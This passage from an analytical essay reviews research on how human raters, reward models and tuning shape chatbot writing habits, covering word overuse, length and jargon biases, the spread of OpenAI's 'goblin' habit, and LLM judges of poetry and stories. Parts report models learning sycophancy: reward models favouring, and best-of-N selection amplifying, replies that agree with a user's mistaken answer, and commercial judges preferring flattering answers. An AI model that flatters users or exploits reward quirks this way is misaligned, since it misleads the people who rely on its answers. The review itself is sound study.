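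Raters can only have taught the model a word if they chose texts that contain it. Juzek and Ward tested this with 201 people in India, recruited through Prolific. GPT-3.5 wrote pairs of abstracts for the same papers, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. People showed no clear preference overall, but when one abstract opened with a sentence containing "delve", about 58% chose the other. Lambert describes a "prefix bias", in which the start of an answer influences the choice too much, so a word people had come to associate with chatbots would count against a text most in the opening. Forcing particular words into a text can also make it worse. For example, "surpasses" reads oddly in the abstract of a study that found nothing that exceeded anything else.

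Juzek and Ward's second attempt, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), was better. They first had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts, and listed the words that the tuned version used more. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version. They then had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts and picked out 30 pairs of similar length, one with many of the listed words and the other with few. Because they didn't force the words in, the two versions should have been about equally well written, though they could still have differed in sentence structure or emphasis.

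Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia where English is widely used, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire. Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. By a simple test, that share is unlikely to be chance across 4,039 choices, but the test assumes the choices were independent. They weren't, because each person made up to 20 choices and well over 100 people judged each pair. Juzek and Ward ran a second analysis that allowed for this and reported a highly significant result, but they tested whether the share differs from zero, when no preference would give 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is weak evidence for a preference.

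Participants chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards and don't put much weight on it. Still, participants seemed to dislike the word whose use had grown most in the tuned model. Neither experiment shows that people like "delve", which played no part in this one because the researchers had removed every text that contained it or another notorious word.

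The second experiment can't settle the question of regional English either, since it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. If people there had the same slight preference, the cause might be age, or the habit of treating certain words as a sign of quality when skimming unfamiliar text. Juzek and Ward raise this last possibility, but their procedure may have hidden it, because they excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks or answering too quickly. Some of AI companies' raters presumably work just as quickly or inattentively.

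Timing also affects every experiment of this kind. Raters who compared answers for the first ChatGPT had never read its prose, but today's participants have been reading it for years and may mark a text down because it sounds like a chatbot.

### How large the leanings are

Some of these results can be put on one scale, the percentage of texts with a given feature that were chosen. If 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones contain a hedge, then 47% of the texts with a hedge were chosen.

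| Feature | Who judged | How often texts with the feature won | What the researchers held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation marks | Volunteer voters | 54% | Nothing |
| Affirmative tone | Volunteer voters | 53% | Nothing |
| Words that tuning made more common | Prolific participants | 52% | Length, topic and the model that wrote the text |
| Expressions of certainty | Raters for training data | 48% | Nothing |
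| Hedges | Raters for training data | 47% | Nothing |

The figures for voters and training data slightly understate the preferences, because they include pairs where both texts had the feature. All five are close to an even split. The raters behind *HelpSteer2-Preference* had a 5.1% preference for the later of two answers, about the same size as the preference for overused words.

If raters favour rhyme about as strongly as voters favour exclamation marks, the hypothetical model that initially rhymes 30% of the time would end up rhyming 33% of the time with β at 1, and 68% with β at 0.1.

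## Whether training copies raters' leanings or exaggerates them

A rater preference of 52% or 54% is much weaker than a chatbot's habit of rhyming in nearly every poem. Strong tuning can account for some of the difference, since it turns a slight preference into a near-rule even when every step works as designed. But the steps can also go wrong. The reward model may learn something other than the preferences raters expressed, tuning may push too hard on the reward model's scores, and developers may train on text that other models wrote, which contains those models' habits.

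### Length, the early case

By 2023 developers knew that RLHF made answers longer, and mostly attributed this to a quirk of the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues grouped a model's answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared reward scores before and after tuning within each group. On WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers that human raters had compared, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from better scores at the same length. That share was 27% for a set of synthetic conversations and 53% for technical questions from Stack Exchange, where answers were already close to the length limit.

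Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and rewarded the language model only for getting close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the one it started from in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the synthetic conversations it won 64%, against 63%. Language models judged these comparisons in place of people, and they may have favored long answers. That can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length training did, yet won only 48% of the time on WebGPT. They suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference policy stops the model from padding with repetition, so it has to add content instead.

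The WebGPT data, the only set with human raters, favoured longer answers least, yet its reward model's scores tracked length most closely, with a correlation of 0.72 among answers to the same question. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that long answers had no advantage, the correlation vanished and the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Balancing throws away data, which may explain some of the drop, but a reward model that had learned much else about the raters' taste should have stayed more accurate.

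Changes to the tuning stage shortened the answers, but they stayed longer than they originally were on every dataset. Singhal and colleagues therefore named the reward models as the main source of the problem.

*One Bias After Another* reports the opposite fault in several newer reward models. For each school maths problem, the researchers compared a wrong answer with a correct one of about 170 words and with the same correct answer padded to about 480. Padding made an older reward model more likely to pick the correct answer, but made several newer ones less likely to, so they could pick a wrong answer because it was shorter. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and overcorrected. The direction of the bias depended on how the developers handled the data, and neither result clearly reflects raters' taste.

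### Five features in matched pairs

Ordinary preference data can't separate a taste for length from a taste for whatever long answers tend to contain. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, addresses this by using pairs of answers that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one of five features: length, structure (meaning lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness.

To make each pair, GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, because rewriting leaves its own traces and both rewrites have them. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from visitors to LMArena's site. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"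 For vagueness, they used research questions about language technology, where a vague answer is clearly a fault.

Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority verdict was used. For four features, the judges were Prolific participants in Britain and the United States who had passed the site's test for AI work. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge.

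They then ran the same pairs through four open reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, and measured skew and miscalibration. Skew is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the percentage in which the model's preference differed from the human majority's. A good reward model should match people's skew even when it isn't 50%, because people may have good reasons to like a feature.

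| Feature | What the altered answer does | How often reward models chose it | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Makes the same points in more words | 60% | 34% |
| Structure | Uses a list in place of prose | 90% | About as often as the models |
| Jargon | Swaps plain words for technical ones | 48% | 21% |
| Sycophancy | Validates the user's opinion | A little less often than people | About 50% |
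| Vagueness | Makes many broad claims and few specific ones | 61% | Much less often than the models |

Overall, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was about 13% for lists and more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. People disliked jargon, but the models had not learned this and were close to indifferent to it.

The correlations of +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people measure how well the amount of a feature predicted which answer won, averaged over these five features. Exaggeration could explain why the reward models' correlation is larger in size, but not why its sign is different, because exaggerating people's mild dislike of these features would have made the correlation more negative.

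If a reward model gets the direction of raters' preference wrong, tuning can move a chatbot away from what they like. Suppose raters choose the rhymed poem only 45% of the time, and the invented model that starts out rhyming 30% of the time is tuned with β at 0.1. A reward model that copied the raters exactly would cut the share of rhymed poems to 5%. One that predicted they would choose the rhymed poem 55% of the time would raise the share to 76%, and a critic looking at the finished chatbot would wrongly conclude that the raters preferred rhyme.

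*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is evidence against the simple explanation that models learned padding, jargon and vagueness from people who like them. That explanation still stands for lists, which people chose about as often as the reward models did. But the paper's human judges may judge differently from raters. They had three or four minutes for each pair, had to write down their reasons, and could judge no more than three pairs per feature. A rater with a queue of tasks and a timer may well be more easily impressed by a long answer full of technical terms.

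### Who chose the winners

The judges in the study also weren't the people who labelled the reward models' training data. All four models learned from a collection called Skywork-Reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* treats its labels as human choices, but *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that most came from AI models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, picked the winner in 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs (73%), and GPT-4 picked it in another 10%. Only 17% had human labels. Nearly half of those pairs concerned safety, where the developers turned labels into preferences by ranking refusal above compliance for harmful requests and below it for harmless ones. That leaves 7,221 pairs, about 9%, based on people's scores for helpfulness. The reward models in the study used a slightly smaller later version of the collection, so the shares may differ a little.

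The change of sign in this study can't show that training reversed human choices, because those choices were a small part of the training data. But it does show how a reward model could drift away from people's taste without any rater being responsible. ArmoRM's preferences presumably derive from human choices indirectly, through an unknown number of other models.

In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the machine labels had about the same correlations with length, sycophancy and vagueness as the study's human judgments. Copying those labels would therefore not have produced the reward models' stronger bias toward long and vague answers.

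Lists beat prose 65.5% of the time in that sample, compared with 90% in matched pairs. The researchers suggest that a feature stands out more when nothing else differs. Other differences between answers would also weaken the preference measured in ordinary data. So small preferences in uncontrolled data, such as the 54% for exclamation marks among LMArena's voters, may understate how often people would choose a feature if the answers were otherwise the same.

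For poetry, the make-up of the collection matters more than any of these percentages. ArmoRM labelled 59,539 pairs, of which about half were maths problems and 794 were creative writing. The data contains very few poems, so a reward model trained on it scores them mostly by extrapolating from other kinds of text.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reduces the skew by training reward models to mark the features down. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and trained the models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

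Miscalibration fell 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For length it fell 3.4 points, with a margin of error of about 14. For lists and sycophancy it rose about four points, also within the margin. The rise is expected, because the new pairs can only penalise a feature, and the reward models already favoured lists and flattery no more than people did. The method corrects a known bias whose direction someone has already checked, rather than improving the model's taste in general.

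A small amount of data can also push a reward model the other way. Zhang and colleagues, who analysed LMArena's votes, added biased pairs to a debiased dataset, where they made up less than 1% of the data. The resulting reward model strongly favoured particular formats, and language models tuned against it exploited that preference. If the same holds for verse, a small batch of comparisons by a few raters who like rhyme could influence a model more than its size suggests.

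### What the reward model already contained

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, which already has associations before it sees any raters' choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models tended to rank words about achievement and independence higher, while the Gemma-based models tended to favor words about love and friendship. The untuned base models showed the same difference.

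To rule out differences in the training data, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical choices and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. It took roughly 100,000 choices to close most of the gap, and even then a reward model built on a third base model, Qwen, differed from the others.

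Two reward models trained on the same raters' judgements can therefore have different values. The experiments tested values rather than style, using small models and single words, so applying the results to verse is a guess. But if a base model's training text ties the word "poem" to rhyme, a reward model built on that base might score rhymed verse higher even before it is trained on any comparisons. Gunderson's point about amateur verse on the web would then apply to the reward model as well as to the chatbot.

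Gaps in the training data can matter as much as its contents. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They used rule-based programs to convert 1,843 pairs of answers, each with a known winner, from mainstream English into AAL. The models picked the winner less often after conversion, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. When the prompt was in AAL, every model scored the same reply higher in mainstream English than in AAL. A chatbot tuned on such scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English.

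Mire and colleagues think this is partly because preference datasets contain little AAL. If so, raters rarely judged it, and the reward models extrapolated from judgements of other text. But the programs that converted the text may have caused some of the effect. AAL speakers who checked one program's output rated it only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model might be penalising odd spelling. On 2,365 pairs of texts where people had written both versions, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL and two had no clear preference. Those texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, unlike a chatbot's usual work, so neither test is decisive. The study also didn't ask raters to judge AAL answers, which would have shown whether the bias came from people or from training.

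The same may be true of free verse. If raters compared few unrhymed poems, any low scores the reward model gives free verse would be extrapolated largely from other kinds of writing.

### How hard tuning pushes

Tuning can only increase behaviour that the reward model scores highly. Shapira and colleagues tested this on flattery with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then checked which group public reward models scored higher on average. The agreeing replies scored higher on 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection, which generates several drafts and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Generating more drafts increased agreement with the mistake on questions where the agreeing replies had scored higher, and reduced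 it on the rest.

They conclude that optimisation amplifies biases but doesn't create them, and that the biases must come from the reward. This fits the evidence on length. But they also treat sycophancy as part of what raters prefer, not a failure of reward modelling. That claim assumes an idealised reward model with unlimited data and no limits on what it can represent, an assumption the length experiments put in doubt. They may still be right about flattery, since the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured it no more than people did.

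The strength of tuning affects how much damage a bad reward model can do. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, answers on the WebGPT dataset averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, compared with 100 before tuning. The stronger penalty made almost no difference on their other two datasets.

### Goblins and other hand-me-downs

Developers rarely publish the history of a verbal habit, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent use of goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The habit grew with later versions, and investigators found it concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times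 the rate in other responses.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explains some of this. To find the other causes, the investigators compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher.

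The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where OpenAI had rewarded it. As mentions of goblins increased in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI then reused its models' outputs as example answers for supervised tuning, which passed the habit on to the next model. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Its supervised tuning data contained many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

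This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it doesn't include the underlying data. Still, the evidence is more direct than anything outsiders have for rhyme, because it links a particular habit to a particular reward and shows that the habit continued after the reward ended. OpenAI doesn't say whether human raters' choices helped to shape the Nerdy reward. Even if they did, the raters were probably not paid to prefer goblins. More likely, the creatures appeared in answers that were playful in the way OpenAI wanted, so rewarding those answers also rewarded the creatures.

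Reward models are also trained on text written by language models, which produced most of the answers in the Skywork collection. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier collection of about 700,000 pairs in which models wrote roughly 90% of the answers and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels. When chatbots do the labelling, their own preferences enter the data. The three commercial models that judged the pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose the flattering answer between 75% and 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

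*One Bias After Another* tested whether reward models favour the prose of particular language models. The researchers roughly measured how much each of 4,800 answers sounded like a given model by comparing its probability under that model with its probability under a panel of others. The scores from all five reward models they tested correlated weakly with this measure. The average correlation was about 0.1, positive or negative, which accounts for around 1% of the variation in how answers ranked, though for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. A language model tuned against such a score could pick up another model's style without training on its text. The effect looks too small to explain a whole style, unless tuning optimises hard for the score or developers repeat the process over several generations.

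This supports Branwen's later suggestion that models now pick up the chatbot style from one another. It also makes a particular model's raters harder to blame for its habits, which may come from a reward set for an older model.

### What is left for the raters

The evidence weakens the case against raters more for some habits than for others. Lists and flattery still look like things people choose, or at least don't mind. Padding, jargon and vagueness now look more like products of training, with machine-made labels and poor generalisation both contributing. Their relative contributions are still unknown, because no published study has measured the same feature in a set of human choices, the reward model trained on them and the finished chatbot. The evidence also comes mostly from open reward models, and commercial developers may rely more on human choices or correct their data more carefully.

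None of these studies gave a reward model matched rhymed and unrhymed poems, so they don't show whether reward models exaggerate raters' preferences about rhyme. The estimate based on Llama's jump from 10% to 60% rhymed completions, that raters would have had to choose the rhymed poem 56% of the time, or 93% under a stronger penalty, assumed that the reward model reproduced their choices faithfully. If the reward model favoured rhyme more than the raters did, a weaker preference would have been enough, and the same jump could have happened even if raters had no preference or slightly preferred free verse.

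## How models judge writing, and how sure they are

Reward models judge writing during training, and one that favoured rhyme more than its raters did would teach a chatbot to rhyme too often. Models also judge writing outside training, as when they grade texts for rankings or advise writers on their stories. If tuning gives models a fixed idea of good writing, that idea should show in these judgements as well as in the models' own prose.

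A model's judgement is narrow if it favours one kind of text regardless of genre, for example by choosing tidy, cheerful verse whether the task was to write a hymn or a free-verse elegy. Its judgement is overconfident if it is more certain than the agreement among competent readers warrants. Suppose 100 experienced readers compare two poems and split 55 to 45, and a model picks the majority's favourite in 98% of repeated runs. A test that only checks for agreement with the majority would give the model full marks despite its overconfidence.

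The difference matters if the model's verdicts are used in training. On the scale that reward models use, a 55% preference is a score gap of 0.2 and a 98% preference is a gap of 3.9. With β at 1, the invented model that starts by rhyming 30% of the time would rhyme 34% of the time after training with the smaller gap and 95% with the larger one.

A model can have narrow taste without being overconfident, and vice versa. If it picked the rhymed poem 60% of the time in every genre, its taste would be narrow but it would not be very certain. Repeated runs measure certainty fairly only if the model's answers can vary. Researchers often set a model to always give its most likely answer, and then it gives the same answer on every run, even when the choice is close.

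### Matched pairs in eight genres

A model can do well on ordinary preference data by spotting mistakes, so its success is little evidence of taste. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to remove the mistakes. They had twenty language models answer creative prompts in English and Chinese, then filtered out about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and publishable, 2 competent but predictable, and 1 formulaic. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, includes a pair of answers only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,800 pairs in eight genres, from poetry to advertising copy.

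| Kind of judge | Models tested | Average accuracy | Range of one model's average in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| Reward models that write out reasons first | 3 | About 65% | 50.3% to 81.8% |
| Chatbots prompted to pick the better text | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% to 68.7% |

Guessing would score 50%. The paper's abstract reports 81.8% for the reasoning reward models, but that is the English average of one of them, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two scored much lower, so the advantage of reasoning comes largely from one model. The abstract also gives 81.8% as the top of a range of scores across genres, but that is a separate result from a standard reward model judging Chinese poetry.

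The poetry scores are too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The Chinese poetry scores are consistent with a set of only 11 pairs, so the lowest score, 18.2%, would mean two right answers, and 81.8% would mean nine. A model that guessed would score at least that far from 50% about 7% of the time, so one or two of the study's 21 models should do so by chance. The English poetry set seems to have had 25 pairs.

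Ying and colleagues describe the standard reward models and the prompted chatbots as no better than chance, which is fair for the averages but not for every model. One standard reward model picked the winner in 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs, far more often than chance would explain. Two others have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one out would raise the average only to 53.5%.

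A judge that agrees with annotators about half the time may be guessing, or its preferences may match theirs in some genres and not others. The English results point towards the second explanation. On scripts, 13 of the 14 chatbots agreed with the annotators less than half the time, and the average was 32%, while on poetry none fell below 50% and the average was 65%. Independent guessing would be unlikely to produce such consistent results, so the chatbots seem to share a preference that matched the annotators' choices in poetry and opposed them in scripts. But there were only about 23 script pairs, and all 14 chatbots judged the same ones, so a few unusual scripts could have produced the whole effect.

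### Stories that Reddit liked

Chatbots do better in *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The researchers paired human-written stories that answered the same prompt on a Reddit writing forum. The winner of each pair had clearly more upvotes despite being posted later, so its lead couldn't come from having had more time to collect them. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. Without that step, a reward model trained on the data strongly preferred the longer story.

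On 2,480 test pairs, the best chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with Reddit's upvotes 73% of the time, and small open models agreed 58% to 66% of the time. Reward models trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%. These scores probably differ from those on WritingPreferenceBench partly because Reddit's writers vary widely in skill, whereas WritingPreferenceBench compares machine-written texts that had already passed a check for errors. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes also depend on humour, timing and an author's reputation. A model might predict some of that without judging the writing.

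The two studies' results on reasoning conflict. When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model to write out its reasons before choosing, accuracy fell to 72%. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons used in training, so the reward model may have learned to produce plausible criticism that had little to do with which story readers liked.

The trained reward model also did poorly on most of the other writing comparisons it was tested on. Fein and colleagues tried it on five other sets, most of them involving machine-written or edited text, and it scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four. This is probably the clearest demonstration that a model can learn a narrow taste from people's choices, although those people were volunteers on one forum, not paid raters.

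Readers also only weakly supported the reward model's strong preferences among machine-written stories. The researchers generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and had the reward model rank them. Ten to 13 people then compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. They chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of only 0.26.

The results also depend on which chatbot does the judging. In the 2025 study *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's creativity scores closely matched those of human annotators. GPT-4o's scores matched them less closely, and it tended to score model-written texts above human-written ones.

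### Broken rules in Tang verse

Judging classical Chinese poetry depends less on taste, because Tang dynasty forms have strict rules for line length, rhyme and tone pattern. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (Ma, Yao and Haensch, 2025), six small open models wrote about 15,000 poems to order, and each model scored the poems of all six from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Two scholars of classical poetry then scored 150 poems, 50 from each of the three models that the others had rated highest.

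The model judges had placed Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek close together, but the scholars gave Qwen an average of 4.53, well ahead of Gemma at 3.76 and DeepSeek at 3.72. They gave Gemma 1.72 for prosody, the handling of tones, rhyme and rhythm. Gemma often broke the rules and sometimes dropped an English word into a Chinese line. The model judges missed this, and their marks for Gemma's prosody had no reliable relation to the scholars' marks (rank correlation −0.18). The two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.62 for how well Gemma's poems suited their themes.

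Prosody was also what the six judges scored most consistently. The comparison with the scholars undermines Ma and colleagues' initial interpretation of this consistency as a sign that the models had reliable criteria for form.

Gemma kept writing quatrains with seven characters to a line when the prompt asked for another form, such as regulated verse with five, much as GPT-4 tends to write rhymed quatrains when asked for poems in the style of Whitman. The judges' prompt named the requested form, so high marks for these quatrains are a sign of narrow judgement. High marks for poems with wrong tones are more likely to reflect an inability to detect the fault, since language models are also bad at recognizing rhyme in English.

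The study was small and tested models that are now old. Only one scholar read each poem, and one of the two scholars co-wrote the paper. The study is worth repeating with current models, which may know the rules much better.

Ma and colleagues call the result an echo chamber, in which models trained on similar text confirm one another's mistakes. Work outside literature supports the idea. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with human raters on answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. When rating whether an answer's language was acceptable, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, with a correlation of 0.36 in both groups, but the correlation between judges and people was only 0.21. When rating whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements, the correlation between judges and people was 0.42, compared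 with 0.47 among people. Adding more judges didn't help with the subjective questions, because the average moved towards the judges' shared taste.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) found something similar in academic literature reviews. Two model judges agreed more than 70% of the time on every quality, including those where they disagreed with experts. High agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right about writing. *SAGE* (2026), which has models interpret literary texts in several rounds of self-checking, reports agreement above 94% among its model evaluators. This shows the procedure is repeatable, but readers might still disagree with its conclusions.

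*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews the research on model judges and reaches the more favourable conclusion that, with good prompts, they agree with people on subjective matters at least as well as people agree with one another. The results of such comparisons depend heavily on their design. An average of several people's ratings is less erratic than one person's, so a model judge compared with the average has an advantage over a person compared with one other person. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, that mismatch alone would have raised the judges' correlation on checkable requirements from 0.42 to 0.52 and made them look better than people.

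### What an author's label does

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested whether judges respond to a text or to what they are told about its author. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote versions of 30 of them. Then 556 people and 13 models compared Queneau's version (in English translation) with GPT-4's and chose the one that better matched the style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped.

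| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's text | Models that chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared to be human | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and models' choices by 34.3. These figures measure changes in choices, not points deducted from a text's score. The shift was larger for each of the 13 models than for people. Plain labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had about the same effect on models, so the wording of the labels was not the cause.

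An authorship label could lead models to choose a text that broke an easily checked rule. One exercise was a lipogram, in this case a text without the letter "e". Queneau's translator managed it, but GPT-4 used the letter nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it was correctly labelled and 64% of the time when the label said a human had written it. People chose it 39% of the time under the correct label and 18% under the false one. There were only 30 to 40 choices in each group, but the models' shift is still large.

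The models' explanations for their choices also changed with the labels. In a larger experiment, 14 models judged one another's versions of the exercises as well as GPT-4's. Swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons. With correct labels, models praised the phonetic spelling in the translator's Cockney version as authentic, but one called it "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels were swapped. Judgements of clarity were the most stable. When a model discussed clarity under both sets of labels, it changed its choice of the clearer text 9% of the time, compared with about 30% for vocabulary, rule-following and fit with the genre.

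The fluency of a model's reasons is therefore a poor guide to how well founded its verdict is. The study is weaker evidence about the judges used in training, which normally compare answers without seeing who wrote them. Even then, a model may recognize a famous text. *What is Good?* (2026), a paper on how models reason about literary quality, warns that this could bias them towards established authors.

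Haverals and Martin suggest that models favour text labelled as human-written because RLHF taught them to defer to human judgement. They also mention that the training text may pair the word "AI" with criticism. Their experiments didn't compare base models with tuned ones, so they can't separate these two causes. People favoured the human label too, so models could have learned the preference from ordinary prose.

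### Advice on damaged stories

In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell if a draft has a problem, and what it is. They made three faulty copies of each of 326 very short stories by deleting a sentence, swapping two sentences, or translating the story into German and back ten times. With the originals, this gave about 1,300 stories, three-quarters of them faulty. Eight models then gave feedback, with instructions to reply "The text is perfect as-is" if they found no problem.

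Most of the advice was sensible. Human annotators gave GPT-4's suggestions 0.83 out of 1 for whether they would improve the story, 0.76 for whether they would fix its biggest problem, and 0.59 for whether they would repair the planted damage. Across all the models, advice was least likely to repair deletions or swaps, which disturb a story's logic more than its sentences. Annotators who wrote their own feedback commented more on coherence, grammar and spelling, while the models commented more on style and on material to add or remove.

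The models' praise was much less reliable. GPT-3.5 called 43% of the stories perfect, but only 29% of those were undamaged. Praising stories at random would have been almost as accurate, since a quarter of all the stories were undamaged. GPT-4 called 25% of the stories perfect, and 40% of those were undamaged. Gemini 1.5 Pro called 7% perfect and was right about half of them.

The experiment's design encouraged these seemingly overconfident judgements. The prompt let the models declare a story perfect but gave them no way to say it was probably fine. Adding two worked examples, one of which called a story perfect, doubled how often the models gave that verdict. The annotators also disagreed about which stories were perfect. Their agreement score was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Such low agreement gives any judge reason to hedge, and it means that a reasonable reader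 might share some of the models' "wrong" verdicts. All eight models are now several generations old.

### Certainty where readers disagree

Measuring overconfidence properly requires two numbers for each pair of texts: the share of readers who prefer one text, and the probability the model assigns to that text being better. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to get the model's number. Researchers can ask the model to state a probability, count its choices over repeated runs, or read the probability it gives to the word "A" or "B" when it answers. They can then square the difference between the model's number and the readers'. If 55% of readers prefer one text and the model picks it in 98% of runs, the squared error is 0.43², or about 0.185.

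Over 30 repeated runs, the average squared error was 0.184 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.122 for Gemma 2 9B, both small open models. Training Gemma to predict how votes would split, instead of which side would win, cut its error to 0.076. However, the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, not human readers. It voted ten times on each pair while playing randomly chosen characters. Because of this, and because the tasks were ordinary chatbot requests, the study is more useful as a method for measuring literary overconfidence than as evidence of it.

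*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual human judgements behind two public datasets. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in the first and 24% in the second. Personal taste in creative writing played a part in 14% of the disagreements examined in the first dataset and 22% in the second, including one over two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". Disagreements about length were about twice as common.

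The reward models tested favoured one answer almost as strongly when raters did not agree on a winner as when they did. One leading model, from the Skywork family, gave the answer it ranked higher an average 84% chance of winning when raters agreed on a winner, and 76% when most raters called the pair a tie. Another, trained to predict scores from 1 to 5, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

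This is partly because developers often keep only the majority's choice when several raters compare the same pair, and train on that. If each of five raters has a 55% chance of choosing one poem, the majority will choose it 59% of the time, and that figure rises with more raters. Training on every rater's choice made the reward models less decisive overall, but the scores within a pair were still about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

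A model's stated confidence can be informative without being well calibrated. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), human annotators and a model judged which of two stories was more like a third, which is easier than judging quality. On most comparisons the model rated its confidence 5 out of 5, the highest rating, and on those it agreed with the annotators 93% of the time. But it also gave 5 out of 5 to some comparisons on which the annotators had little confidence, and on those it agreed with them only about two-thirds of the time.

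None of these studies compared a model's certainty with the votes of many readers on poems or stories, and no such study appears to exist. There is therefore better evidence that models judge literary writing narrowly than that they are overconfident about it, though much of the evidence for narrow judgement is indirect. The chatbots all seemed to have a blind spot for scripts, Tang verse in the wrong form could still score well, and a reward model trained on one forum's votes was of little use elsewhere.

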